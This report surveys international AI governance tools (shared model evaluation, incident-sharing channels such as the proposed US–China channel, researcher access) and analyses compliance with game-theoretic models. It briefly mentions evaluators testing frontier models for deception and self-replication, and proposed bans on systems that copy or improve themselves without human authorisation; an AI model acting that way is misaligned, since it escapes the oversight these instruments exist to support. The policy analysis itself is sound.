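# International cooperation tools for AI: shared evaluation, information exchange and research access, and their track record

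## What these instruments are and how their success is measured

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Neither government had yet explained what would count as an incident or which agency would use the channel, as the news site VietNamNet noted in *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*.

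The channel is a lightweight instrument, meaning an international arrangement whose members are asked to follow certain procedures, such as testing a model, reporting an accident or admitting an outside researcher, without limiting what they may develop. Most are voluntary and have a small staff. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many of these instruments for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, and have put some into practice. They fall into three families: shared evaluation, information exchange and research access.

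### Who takes part

Developers are the companies that train frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada as each having such an institute or a close equivalent by early 2025. China had no official national institute at that point, though five Chinese institutions together did comparable work. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests models under agreements with developers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) links such institutes. It was called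 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research also test models.

Some older international bodies matter too. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich market economies, adopted a set of AI principles in 2019. The G7, made up of seven large industrial democracies, produced a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 through its Hiroshima AI Process. The United Nations, which includes nearly every state, committed in 2024 to creating an international scientific panel on AI. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, observe that small clubs like the OECD and the G7 can often set policy sooner because their members already agree on a good deal. The drawback for AI is that China belongs to neither.

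### Three families of instrument

In shared evaluation, several governments or companies share the methods, work or results of testing AI models. Two institutes may agree on the same test questions and scoring rules and then work separately. They may test one model together, as the British and American institutes did with OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Or one may run the tests and send the other its findings. Mutual recognition, which goes furthest, is an agreement to accept another country's test results without repeating the tests. Scholefield and colleagues think institutes would probably need mutual recognition under any international agreement, because an institute may get deep access and the necessary security clearance only for models from its own country.

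Sharing tests risks leaks. A developer that sees the questions in advance can train its model to pass them, and a detailed finding that a model is good at cyberattacks gives attackers some help. The larger risk is probably false confidence that a model is safe. Small changes in a prompt's wording can shift a model's score considerably, and UK AISI has warned that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. If one institute makes a mistake, mutual recognition spreads it to the others.

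Information exchange is the regular or emergency sharing of facts about risks, tests or incidents between governments or companies. Incident notification is its urgent form, a warning to another party that something has gone wrong and may affect it. With AI, a company usually has the facts first, but a foreign government may need them, so the company has to tell its own government, which then warns the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that Washington and Beijing would each first need a domestic system that requires companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

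The sender of a warning carries most of the risk, because a useful warning describes a weakness, often before anyone has fixed it, and the recipient may be a rival. Triolo thought a US–China channel could stay useful in times of tension, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

Research access is permission, and the practical means, for outsiders to study a model, dataset, sample or platform they do not own. The owner grants it to academics, private evaluators or a government institute. Pre-release access lets an outside evaluator study a model before its launch. The degree of access varies widely. With black-box access, an evaluator types in requests and reads the answers, as any customer would. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine the model's inner workings, including its weights (the numbers it has learned in training), and in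 the fullest form can train the model further. Grey-box access falls between the two.

The owner's main fear here is theft, because an attacker who obtains the weights can remove a model's safety filters and retrain it for harmful work. One answer, which Scholefield and colleagues take from work by Merlin Stein and others, is for private evaluators with black-box access to run the tests that are numerous and not very sensitive, while public bodies with security clearances run the tests for critical risks. Outsiders also face a risk, because an owner who can withdraw access has some influence over what they publish.

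One agreement can cover more than one family of instruments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the US–China dialogue to include an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release, alongside the alert channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

### Procedures, limits and soft law

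Many of the better-known proposals for AI treaties would set a ceiling on AI development. Tolga Bilge's draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which Scholefield and colleagues review, bases its limits on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10²³ operations, and nobody could develop one above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Such a treaty needs limits that every party accepts, a way to catch those who exceed them, and regular revision, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computation.

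A lightweight instrument has no such number. A company that runs the agreed test and reports the result has met its obligation, however large the model and however alarming the result. This makes these instruments easier for governments to accept, but it is also the main reason to doubt that they are enough. Shared evaluation is no longer lightweight when it is used to enforce a limit. For example, Scholefield and colleagues propose audits under an international network of AI safety institutes and would give that network authority to pause development.

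Most lightweight instruments are soft law, meaning written international commitments that are not legally binding. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, treat soft law as a spectrum that runs from fully binding treaties at one end to purely political positions at the other. On their definition a non-binding promise counts as soft law if it creates expectations about future conduct. (A minority of writers use "soft" for commitments that are vague, whether or not they bind.)

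Guzman and Meyer offer several explanations for why governments negotiate agreements that aren't binding. Sometimes the parties only need a common rule, such as which side of the road to drive on, and a non-binding agreement provides one with less bureaucracy. Sometimes they expect that somebody will break the agreement. Breaking a binding promise damages the violator's reputation and invites retaliation, and the other parties don't gain what the violator loses, so everyone may prefer a promise that does less damage when broken. And sometimes nobody knows whether a rule will still make sense later, and a non-binding commitment makes it easier for one state to depart from the rule and lead the others to change it too. This last explanation fits AI testing well, since the methods are immature and the models change quickly.

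There are also political reasons to prefer non-binding agreements. Maas and Villalobos note a broader shift in US policy towards them and away from treaties. Some AI governance researchers favour soft law simply because they think rivalry among the US, China and the EU has made treaties unachievable for now.

Soft law and lightweight instruments are nevertheless different categories. The SALT II treaty of 1979 limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons. The Reagan administration declined to seek its ratification in 1982, yet both countries voluntarily followed its limits for several years without a legal obligation to do so. By contrast, the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident legally requires its parties to warn others of an accident whose radiation may cross a border, but it does not restrict how many reactors they build. Several precedents in other fields are also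 binding but procedural. Their procedural duties make them worth comparing with AI instruments, although their legal force may account for some of their success.

### Adoption, compliance, effect and enforcement

Governments tend to present a new instrument by listing who has signed it. The list shows adoption, which is whether states or companies sign up, but not compliance, effect or enforcement. Compliance is whether signatories follow the instrument's terms. Effect is the difference between what they do under the instrument and what they would have done without it. Enforcement is any negative consequence of failing to comply, from bad publicity to loss of market access or a legal penalty.

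Compliance and effect are the two measures people most often confuse. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, gives the example of the international whaling treaties. For most of their history, they set total catch quotas at roughly the level the whaling industry wanted. Compliance was nearly perfect, but the quotas had little effect. Even the compliance figure was doubtful, because evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data to appear compliant. Compliance can also be accidental. When the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed, pollution fell with output, and those states met many of their environmental commitments without doing anything to carry them out.

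A pledge can have high adoption and full compliance without changing what its members do. Suppose twelve companies train frontier models, and ten of them already test every new model for hacking ability before launch. Governments draw up a pledge to run exactly this test, and only those ten companies sign it. A year later, an inspector finds that every signatory has tested every model. Adoption is ten out of twelve, compliance is 100%, and all the members test while none of the outsiders do. But if all ten would have kept testing without the pledge, its effect is zero. Crediting the pledge with the gap between members and outsiders is a selection effect, the error of attributing to an instrument behaviour that its members would have shown anyway.

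Now suppose a harder pledge had required companies to hand each model to a foreign institute a month before launch, which none of them had done or planned to do. If ten sign and four comply, compliance drops to 40%, but the pledge has changed the behavior of four companies instead of none. Raustiala argues more generally that low compliance does not by itself show that an agreement is ineffective, and that high compliance can be a sign of an ineffective agreement.

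An agreement's effect should be measured against what would have happened without it, which may differ from what happened before. If competition would have pushed three of the ten companies to drop their hacking tests, the easy pledge had an effect even though the number of companies testing never changed. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, suggest estimating it from the state of affairs when the parties signed, or from the trend in the years before, though they admit that both estimates are crude. They use "depth of cooperation" to mean how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, and they compare a state choosing a treaty to a school orchestra choosing its programme. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals can still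 play with few mistakes if it picks easy pieces, so a listener who counts the mistakes learns little about the value of rehearsal unless she also knows how hard the music was.

The same caution applies to enforcement. An agreement may go for years without punishing anyone because its members are conscientious, because it requires so little that cheating brings no benefit, or because nobody checks. Downs and colleagues think the second explanation covers most of the treaties they consider, which require states to cut back on harmful behaviour such as tariffs or arms increases. A record without punishments is therefore weak evidence that an instrument could do without penalties if it became more demanding. Most lightweight instruments for AI have no formal penalties, and a member that fails to comply mainly risks its reputation and others' willingness to keep sharing.

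### What different kinds of evidence can show

Design papers describe how an instrument would work and what difficulties it might face. They help readers spot missing parts, such as when nobody in an alert system is responsible for sending the alert, but they cannot show that any government would sign. Theoretical work identifies the conditions under which a state gains by joining or by cheating, but its predictions depend on assumptions about gains and losses that nobody has measured precisely for AI.

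The record in AI is the most direct evidence, but it is short, since the first AI safety institutes date only from late 2023. Much of the public information about joint tests and access agreements comes from the institutes and developers that took part, and it covers adoption and completed work far better than whether anyone behaved differently as a result. Case histories from nuclear safety, health or chemicals run over decades and include emergencies, so they can show whether parties comply with a duty to notify when notifying is embarrassing. However, these fields change more slowly than AI does, and researchers are more likely to write up the famous successes and disasters than the instruments that quietly lapsed.

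Statistical studies compare many countries or companies at once, which reduces the risk of giving a single vivid case too much weight. However, they are prone to selection effects, since the states that join an agreement usually differed from the others beforehand. Field experiments address this by randomly assigning a measure, such as a factory inspection or a published rating, so that the groups with and without it are alike on average at the start. This makes them the strongest evidence on effect, but they are also the hardest method to apply to relations between governments, because researchers can hardly randomise which states join a treaty.

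## What has been proposed for AI

In 2023, AI developers could choose who examined their models. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023), Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues listed only six outside organisations that tested for large-scale risks, most of which worked on deception, self-replication, cyberattacks or biological weapons. They worried that developers would pick lenient evaluators, and that evaluators would lower their standards to win work.

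### A consortium to assign the tests

One proposal was an international consortium of developers and independent evaluators that would also advise governments. A developer would apply to the consortium before training a model, and the consortium would class the model as "frontier" or "fringe", mainly by the amount of computation its training needed. Fringe models are comparable to the best of an earlier generation, so evaluators already have proven tests for them. A frontier model may have abilities that nobody has thought to test for, so evaluators would keep probing it during training.

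The consortium would assign each evaluation to an organisation with the right expertise, which would write a report recommending approval or rejection. If an evaluator found an unexpected danger, the consortium would quickly warn the other evaluators and developers, much as security researchers tell each other about a software flaw that has no fix yet. It could also coordinate a response, such as a pause by every developer whose models might have the same dangerous ability.

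Most of the safeguards are meant to protect the evaluators' independence. The consortium would fix the price of each kind of evaluation, which would give evaluators a reason to cover neglected risks but might require an exception to US antitrust law. Those with a conflict of interest could be members without taking part in decisions. The consortium might also hide from a developer which evaluator had judged its model, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic in a field where most people know each other.

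The proposal leaves open how to fund the consortium. Fees from developers would make it dependent on the companies it examines, and a government that disliked a decision could threaten to cut its subsidy. One model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose member states pay in proportion to their GDP but have one vote each. Some of the larger contributors have tried to use their funding to gain influence there, mostly without success.

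Enforcement is the larger gap. The proposal does not specify what would happen if a developer ignored a recommendation to reject its model, or never applied in the first place. A consortium with no way to enforce its recommendations could still produce better tests, but a developer that expected a bad result would have good reason to stay out.

### What government institutes could tell each other

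Governments have since set up their own testing institutes. When the Network first met in November 2024, its members promised to share research findings, test results and tools "as appropriate". In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, Thurnherr (2025) tries to work out what that phrase should mean for the British and American institutes, which have the most to share because leading developers are based in their countries.

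Under her method, an institute first considers whether sharing a piece of information would build trust, increase other institutes' capacity or help them agree. If it would, the institute then checks whether the information is sensitive or belongs to a company, and whether a leak may help someone build more capable models or misuse existing ones. If neither risk applies, it shares by default. If either clearly applies, it withholds the information from the Network, though it might still tell a trusted ally. If the answer is unclear, it decides case by case. The method sorts the main kinds of information as follows.

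| Treatment | Information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons from building an institute, research agendas, standards for testing and for managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research results, forecasts of risks and capabilities, detailed test methods, test results after a model's launch |
| Withhold from the Network | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, test results before a model's launch, pre-release access, model weights and other trade secrets |

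Detailed test methods are difficult to share safely because a good test of a dangerous ability includes techniques for drawing that ability out of the model. Another institute needs those techniques to repeat the test, but a criminal could use them to exploit the same ability.

Test results become easier to share on the day a model launches. Before then, a leak could reveal a company's plans to its competitors, and the company might stop cooperating with its own government's institute, which relies on that cooperation as long as it cannot compel companies to hand over information. But if institutes wait until launch, other countries might learn about a dangerous ability only when the public can already use it. Thurnherr expects the judgments about what to share to change if institutes gain legal powers over companies.

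She also sees a danger in sharing too much. If every institute adopts the same methods, they may all miss the same problem, and an institute that has persuaded others to follow its strategy may find it harder to change course. The scheme has no enforcement. Each institute would decide which of its own information is sensitive and would face no penalty for classing too much of it that way.

Reports of cyber incidents are on the list of information to withhold because they can show attackers where a company is vulnerable. Yet other governments would urgently want to know if a frontier model's weights were stolen.

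### A channel between Washington and Beijing

In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, propose sending that kind of warning to a rival. They published their provisional design in 2026, after President Trump's visit to Beijing and before the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel.

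The proposed channel would include only the US and China, on the grounds that they lead in frontier AI and that more parties would bring more competing agendas. It would carry factual, technical information about sudden events in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is attacked or misused, endangering life or property on a scale that needs an urgent response. Examples include a criminal group stealing model weights and a compromised AI system attacking infrastructure in several countries. A gradual decline in a model's performance would not count.

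Civilian agencies would run the channel, because military contacts are especially likely to break down in a political dispute. On the American side, the State Department could lead, with CAISI supplying technical expertise and contacts with developers. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, or the regulator could lead so that warnings reach technical staff faster. Officials would use the channel for routine exchanges so that it still worked in an emergency. A three-tier framework would govern when they use the channel and how it operates in each case. The framework draws on distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes between sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them.

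The main safeguard is the narrow scope. The channel would only carry messages, neither side would have to send any, and officials would not use it to assign blame or exchange intelligence. The two states would handle attacks on each other through different channels. This last rule may be hard to follow, because a company that discovers a theft may need weeks to find out whether the thief was working for a government, and a warning is most useful in the first hours.

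The design has no penalty for a government that stays silent. Elmgren and Koh rely on both governments believing that they benefit, which would also make it harder for China to demand concessions in return for taking part. They acknowledge that neither country has a mature domestic system for reporting AI incidents, which Triolo thought would have to come first. They would open the channel anyway, because building those systems may take too long. That seems reasonable for a channel that would require little of either government.

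### Which joint work is safe between rivals

A warning channel exposes little, but other kinds of cooperation can help a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging joint work by whether it would advance dangerous AI capabilities (in general or for the rival in particular), leak sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm.

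Agreeing on a common definition of an AI incident carries fairly little risk. The negotiators would mostly be writing down what both sides already know, so the work would not make anyone's models more capable. They could describe categories of accident without revealing the details of a real one, and neither side would need access to the other's computers. Governments and companies could still try to steer the definition to their own advantage, as they often do with international standards. Bucknall and colleagues consider this risk manageable because the most influential standards bodies still work well.

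A joint test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks raises three problems. First, to measure the model's full ability, testers have to draw out its best performance, and the techniques for doing so can also improve a rival's models. Evaluators found, for instance, that asking a language model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their reasoning models. Second, a realistic test may require sharing knowledge of how a country's own networks are defended. Third, if the partners work on the same systems, one of them could tamper with the test or the model.

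Bucknall and colleagues leave room for some joint evaluations between rivals, since testing whether a model produces false or biased answers requires few secrets. But they consider it harder to cooperate on evaluations and shared infrastructure than on common protocols or research on verification, meaning ways to check another party's claims about its models or computers. Verification research is also risky, because a partner could build a hidden flaw into the tools and later use it to fake compliance. Developing the tools in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw would make that more difficult.

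The test considers the risks of cooperation but not the benefits, so an area may pass because the work is harmless and would change very little. For example, a shared definition of an incident is useful only if somebody later reports incidents under it, and governments may be less willing to do that than to agree on the definition.

Experts from rival countries seem to agree on some common interests. In May 2026, researchers, companies and officials met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety research. The resulting agreement had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. They thought research on managing AI's risks was often in everyone's interest, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. Models with openly published weights are a good example, because they spread across borders as soon as a developer releases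 them and nobody can recall them. The contributors also wanted shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI and secure access for independent evaluators. The agreement only sets research priorities, so it does not commit any government to these measures.

### From comparing methods to accepting results

Two institutes can test the same model and reach different conclusions because they define the risks differently or set different tasks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, proposes dealing with these differences gradually. Researchers from Renmin University and the University of Cambridge led the project, and contributors included Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, as well as some European organisations.

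The institutes would begin by exchanging methods and agreeing how to classify risks, set test conditions and present results. They could then develop test questions together and jointly attack a model under controlled conditions. They would report what each evaluation covered and distinguish the dangers of the model itself from those that remain with its safeguards on. Countries would gradually explore mutual recognition only once results were comparable.

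This order makes sense, but some steps are harder than others. Comparing methods is largely a technical task. To accept a foreign result, a government must also believe that the foreign institute was competent and honest, and that the developer gave it the real model. The proposal would help somewhat by having outsiders review a company's safety commitments, then check how its model behaves, and eventually use technical means such as secure hardware to confirm what the company had done. They would also retest after corrections and review major new versions.

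Rival countries would probably run into trouble well before mutual recognition. Joint attacks on a model raise the concerns about leaks and tampering that Bucknall and colleagues describe. To address these, the proposal would run controlled pilots and choose fields that suit the risks and the state of governance in each country, while leaving different national systems in place. It would not punish a country that stayed at the first step.

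The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Most of the countries assessed would therefore need to build these arrangements at home before they could contribute much to an international system. The Conference recommends common incident report forms, specialist contacts in each country, response deadlines and joint exercises.

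### The case for binding rules

Some critics think voluntary procedures are far too weak. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), organised by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, asks governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. The campaign gives examples of prohibitions without endorsing a particular list. They include a ban on deploying models that help people make weapons of mass destruction and a ban on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. National regulators would license advanced models, audit them and punish violations. An international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would verify compliance.

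The argument for this is strong. A procedure that ends with a report leaves the decision to the developer, who may have spent billions on a model and fear that a competitor is about to launch. If one country imposes strict rules, developers can move to another. Safety rules also tend to improve after accidents, which would be too late if the first major accident is irreversible. Scholefield and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their proposal for a conditional treaty.

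UN Secretary-General António Guterres added political weight to the demand for oversight on 23 November 2026, when he called for a global framework for managing AI risk within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The campaign's own deadline was then only five weeks away, which shows how far governments were from meeting its goal.

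Inspectors cannot enforce a ban without a test. If governments prohibited models that give substantial help with biological weapons, they would have to decide how much help is substantial, measure it in the same way and trust each other's measurements. Shared evaluation is meant to develop these methods. Guterres suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). In July he had also spoken of the benefits of countries aligning how they test systems and measure risk, according to *From AI to 'killer robots'* by UNRIC, a UN information centre. The red lines campaign also sees a role for the Network in verification.

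A rule can be binding without any means of verifying compliance. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites as precedents both the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975, which created no verification body, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997, which did. That body has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. For AI, Bucknall and colleagues say that methods for verifying how much computation a developer uses are still at an early stage, and that existing mathematical methods for proving software safe are inadequate for language models.

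Governments that want a binding agreement have good reason to start with shared tests, even though the tests alone would not stop a developer from releasing a model after a bad result.

### The doubt that great powers will take part

Other sceptics think the proposals ask for too much. Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that neither the US nor China has enough reason to accept an agreement that the other could also accept. American companies build most frontier models, and the US controls much of the supply of advanced chips. If Washington wanted safer models, it could regulate them at home without making concessions. Enforceable agreements would also require both countries to give outsiders some access to models or training processes that they increasingly treat as strategic secrets.

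Leicht does not expect other countries to make up for this. He thinks they understand AI less well than the two leading powers and have little leverage over either, and that Washington may see their proposals as an attempt to catch up. He also thinks diplomacy is too slow. Negotiators may spend a year on deepfakes and copyright before their leaders realize that AI is a security issue and reopen the negotiations. The EU's AI Act nearly failed in a similar way when the subject became politically important halfway through.

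Events in September 2026 gave this view some support. Trump called warnings that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. That week, Guterres asked the leading AI countries to establish contact, exchange information and agree on some common guardrails.

Yet the US and China agreed that month to create an incident channel. Elmgren and Koh had already noticed that the two governments' views of the risks were moving closer. They thought Anthropic's decision to limit the release of its Mythos model had changed the Trump administration's approach and helped lead to an executive order on oversight of frontier models. In China, President Xi had spoken of the danger of losing control of technology, and the country's 2025 national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and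 epidemics.

The agreement is a problem for the broadest version of Leicht's argument, but it fits quite well with his prediction that international AI governance will consist of narrow deals that follow a frightening event or an alarming new system. His main example is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country and won support from the United States, Russia and China, although it did not last. He wants experts to prepare short, practical texts in advance for leaders to use in a crisis meeting.

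Much of the work on lightweight instruments is useful preparation for such a meeting. Officials can adopt an incident definition or a reporting form without accepting a larger institution or revealing their country's model weights. Leicht's objection is much more damaging to plans that depend on deep access to a rival's models, including mutual recognition between the US and China.

Design papers can't establish how many governments and companies will join, though careful authors can identify a probable leak, as Thurnherr does with test methods, or make sure that the parts of a plan fit together. Elmgren and Koh infer willingness to take part from speeches and official plans. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ended their paper by proposing workshops to gather the views of developers, evaluators and regulators before drafting a final version.

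## What theory predicts about joining and complying

A government considering whether to join one of these instruments has to guess what the other members will do after signing. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, distinguishes coordination problems, in which each party wants to do what the others do, from collaboration problems, in which each party does best by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. Choosing a common test format is mostly a coordination problem, and admitting an incident is a collaboration problem.

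### Choosing a common format

Suppose the British and Japanese institutes record the results of their hacking tests in different formats, so neither can use the other's results without redoing the work. If they settle on one format, both save time. The agreement needs no inspectors or penalties because neither institute has a reason to return to its old format, which would mostly make its own results harder to use.

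The institutes may still disagree over which format to choose. Suppose a shared British format would be worth 5 a year to Britain and 3 to Japan, which would have to rewrite its software, and a shared Japanese format would be worth the reverse. Each would prefer the other's format to none, but each will push for its own. Game theorists call this the "battle of the sexes", after a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, complain that legal scholars neglect it. They cite a search by Richard McAdams that found more than 3,000 law articles mentioning the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of cheating, and only 75 mentioning the battle of the sexes. They also argue that market power can decide whose standard wins. In AI, that would probably favour whatever the large American developers already use.

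Some formats also impose a burden. Abbott (2000) notes in *International “Standards” and International Governance* that states and companies use standards both to coordinate behaviour and to limit it. If a test format required two weeks of attacks on every model, a short-staffed institute could stop after three days and report the test as complete. Institutes would then gain by cheating, which would give them a collaboration problem.

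### Admitting an incident

Consider two governments whose companies both train frontier models. In each round, each government has one incident it could report. A report is worth B to the recipient, which can look for the same flaw in its own country's models. Sending it harms the sender by c, through embarrassment, lost business or clues for attackers.

Let B = 10 and c = 4. If both governments report, each gains 6. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one reports, it loses 4 and the other gains 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because in a single round each government does better by staying silent whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both reported than if neither did.

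Repetition can change the result, because a government that conceals an incident may stop receiving the other side's reports. Downs and colleagues use a repeated game of this kind to study tariffs. The harshest punishment in their game is the "grim" strategy, under which cooperation never resumes after a violation.

To apply the same idea to incident reports, let d be the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that each side puts on the next round relative to the present one. Let p be the chance in each round that the other side catches a government concealing incidents, which ends sharing for good.

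If both sides always report, each earns B − c in every round, and the value of all the rounds together is

(B − c) + d(B − c) + d²(B − c) + … = (B − c) / (1 − d).

Now suppose one side always conceals while the other reports. It earns B in the first round. With probability 1 − p the other side notices nothing, and the next round starts from the same position. Otherwise sharing ends, and both sides earn nothing from then on. If V is the value of concealing, then

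V = B + d(1 − p)V, so V = B / (1 − d(1 − p)).

Reporting is at least as good as concealing when

(B − c) / (1 − d) ≥ B / (1 − d(1 − p)).

Multiplying both sides by the two denominators, which are positive, gives

(B − c)(1 − d + dp) ≥ B(1 − d).

Subtracting (B − c)(1 − d) from both sides leaves

(B − c)dp ≥ c(1 − d),

and solving for d gives

d ≥ c / (c + (B − c)p).

The table shows the lowest discount factor at which sharing holds when B = 10.

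| Chance of discovery in each round (p) | Reporting costs 4 | Reporting costs 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Detection matters even in a voluntary exchange. Without fines, a member that conceals an incident risks losing only the other side's future reports. The other side will withhold those reports only if it learns of the concealment, and from outside, a concealed incident looks the same as a year without incidents. As the probability of detection, p, approaches zero, the required discount factor approaches 1, so even a very patient government would conceal incidents.

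This is a problem for Elmgren and Koh's proposed US–China channel, which relies on both governments believing that they benefit. Both sides would gain from sharing in all six cases in the table, but with a discount factor of 0.7 they would keep sharing in only one. Journalists, security researchers, whistleblowers and domestic reporting laws would help keep both governments honest from outside the channel.

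Guzman (2003) lists several ways for states to make their promises more credible by increasing the consequences of breaking them. They can sign a formal treaty, accept mandatory dispute resolution or set up monitoring. Few of the lightweight instruments proposed for AI include a binding treaty or a tribunal, so their credibility would depend mostly on monitoring.

Most of the model's many omissions make honest reporting look easier than it is. For example, the model ignores the time between incidents. Downs and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5%. With one round a year, that is enough to sustain sharing when reporting costs 4, even if the chance of discovery is only 0.1. With one round every five years, the discount factor falls to 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, which is too low to sustain sharing at the same chance of discovery.

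Governments also lose more by reporting some incidents than others. Suppose d is 0.9, p is 0.25, and a government loses 4 by reporting an ordinary incident and 20 by reporting a rare one. If it conceals one incident, it has a one-in-four chance of losing future exchanges worth 54, so its expected loss is 13.5. It would therefore report the ordinary incident and hide the rare one. An exchange could run smoothly for years and still not pass on the most important warning.

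The model also assumes that nobody raises a false alarm. In practice, a government may suspect concealment when the other side had nothing to report. If it ended the exchange at every suspicion, the exchange would not last long, but if it were more forgiving, the other side would risk less by concealing incidents. In a larger group, a member that stops sharing in protest also punishes the honest members. And even an honest government cannot report an incident that its companies have not told it about.

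### Whether failures are deliberate

The model leaves out officials who report because it is their job, or who fail to report because they don't have the staff. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, think such officials explain most of what happens. They assume that states tend to keep their agreements, and admit that nobody can prove either this assumption or its opposite. Governments don't have the resources to reassess the pros and cons of every obligation, so following the rule is usually easiest. Governments also helped write the agreement, and presumably bargained for terms they could accept.

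On this view, which its critics named the managerial school, governments seldom break an agreement deliberately. Most failures come from vague wording, lack of capacity, or social and economic changes that take longer than expected. For example, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required members to report how much of certain chemicals they consumed each year. Four years later, only about half had fully complied. An expert group found that most of those that had not reported were developing countries that needed technical help to do so. Many countries may have the same difficulty with AI, since the World Internet Conference found that most of those it assessed lack stable arrangements for reporting incidents.

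Vague wording gives officials room to satisfy the letter of an agreement while avoiding its purpose. World trade rules prohibited import quotas, so when American steelmakers wanted protection from Japanese competition, the Nixon administration's lawyers arranged for Japanese producers to limit their own sales "voluntarily". Chayes and Chayes leave open whether this broke the rules. A duty to report "serious" AI incidents would give companies and governments similar room. The managerial remedies are clearer definitions, technical and financial help, more openness, and discussion of disputed cases.

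Downs and colleagues argue that compliance is high mostly because the promises are undemanding, and they use a model of tariffs to show why harder promises need more enforcement. In the model, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to reduce them. They can sustain a cut of 5% if each threatens only to suspend the agreement for two periods when the other cheats. But even a threat to abandon the agreement forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating as the cut gets deeper.

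Both schools can cite the history of oil pollution by tankers as support. International rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but they had little success from 1954 to 1978, when discharges ran from three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and nearly all owners complied despite the expense. The managerial school credits openness, since an inspector can see a tank more easily than a discharge in the open ocean. Downs and colleagues point out that port authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost to its operator of about $20,000 a day. In terms of the sharing game, both the chance of detection and the penalty rose, so the case doesn't show which mattered more.

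Real governments also forgive more than the model's players do. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although a treaty limiting missile defences required such radars to be on the edge of the country and face outwards. The United States protested for years and tied the issue to progress on new arms agreements, but never seriously tried to leave the treaty. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes take this as evidence that agreements can survive serious breaches. But the American pressure was also a form of informal enforcement. Dai credits Downs and colleagues with showing that expecting punishment for dramatic violations helped sustain some US–Soviet arms agreements that had no formal enforcement provisions.

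High compliance with an easy agreement fits both theories, so the better test is who fails to comply and when. The managerial school would gain support if missing reports came mainly from countries with few trained staff, were as common on harmless matters as on embarrassing ones, and became rarer after those countries received a standard form and some training. It would gain even more support if states regularly made and kept demanding promises with no threat of a penalty.

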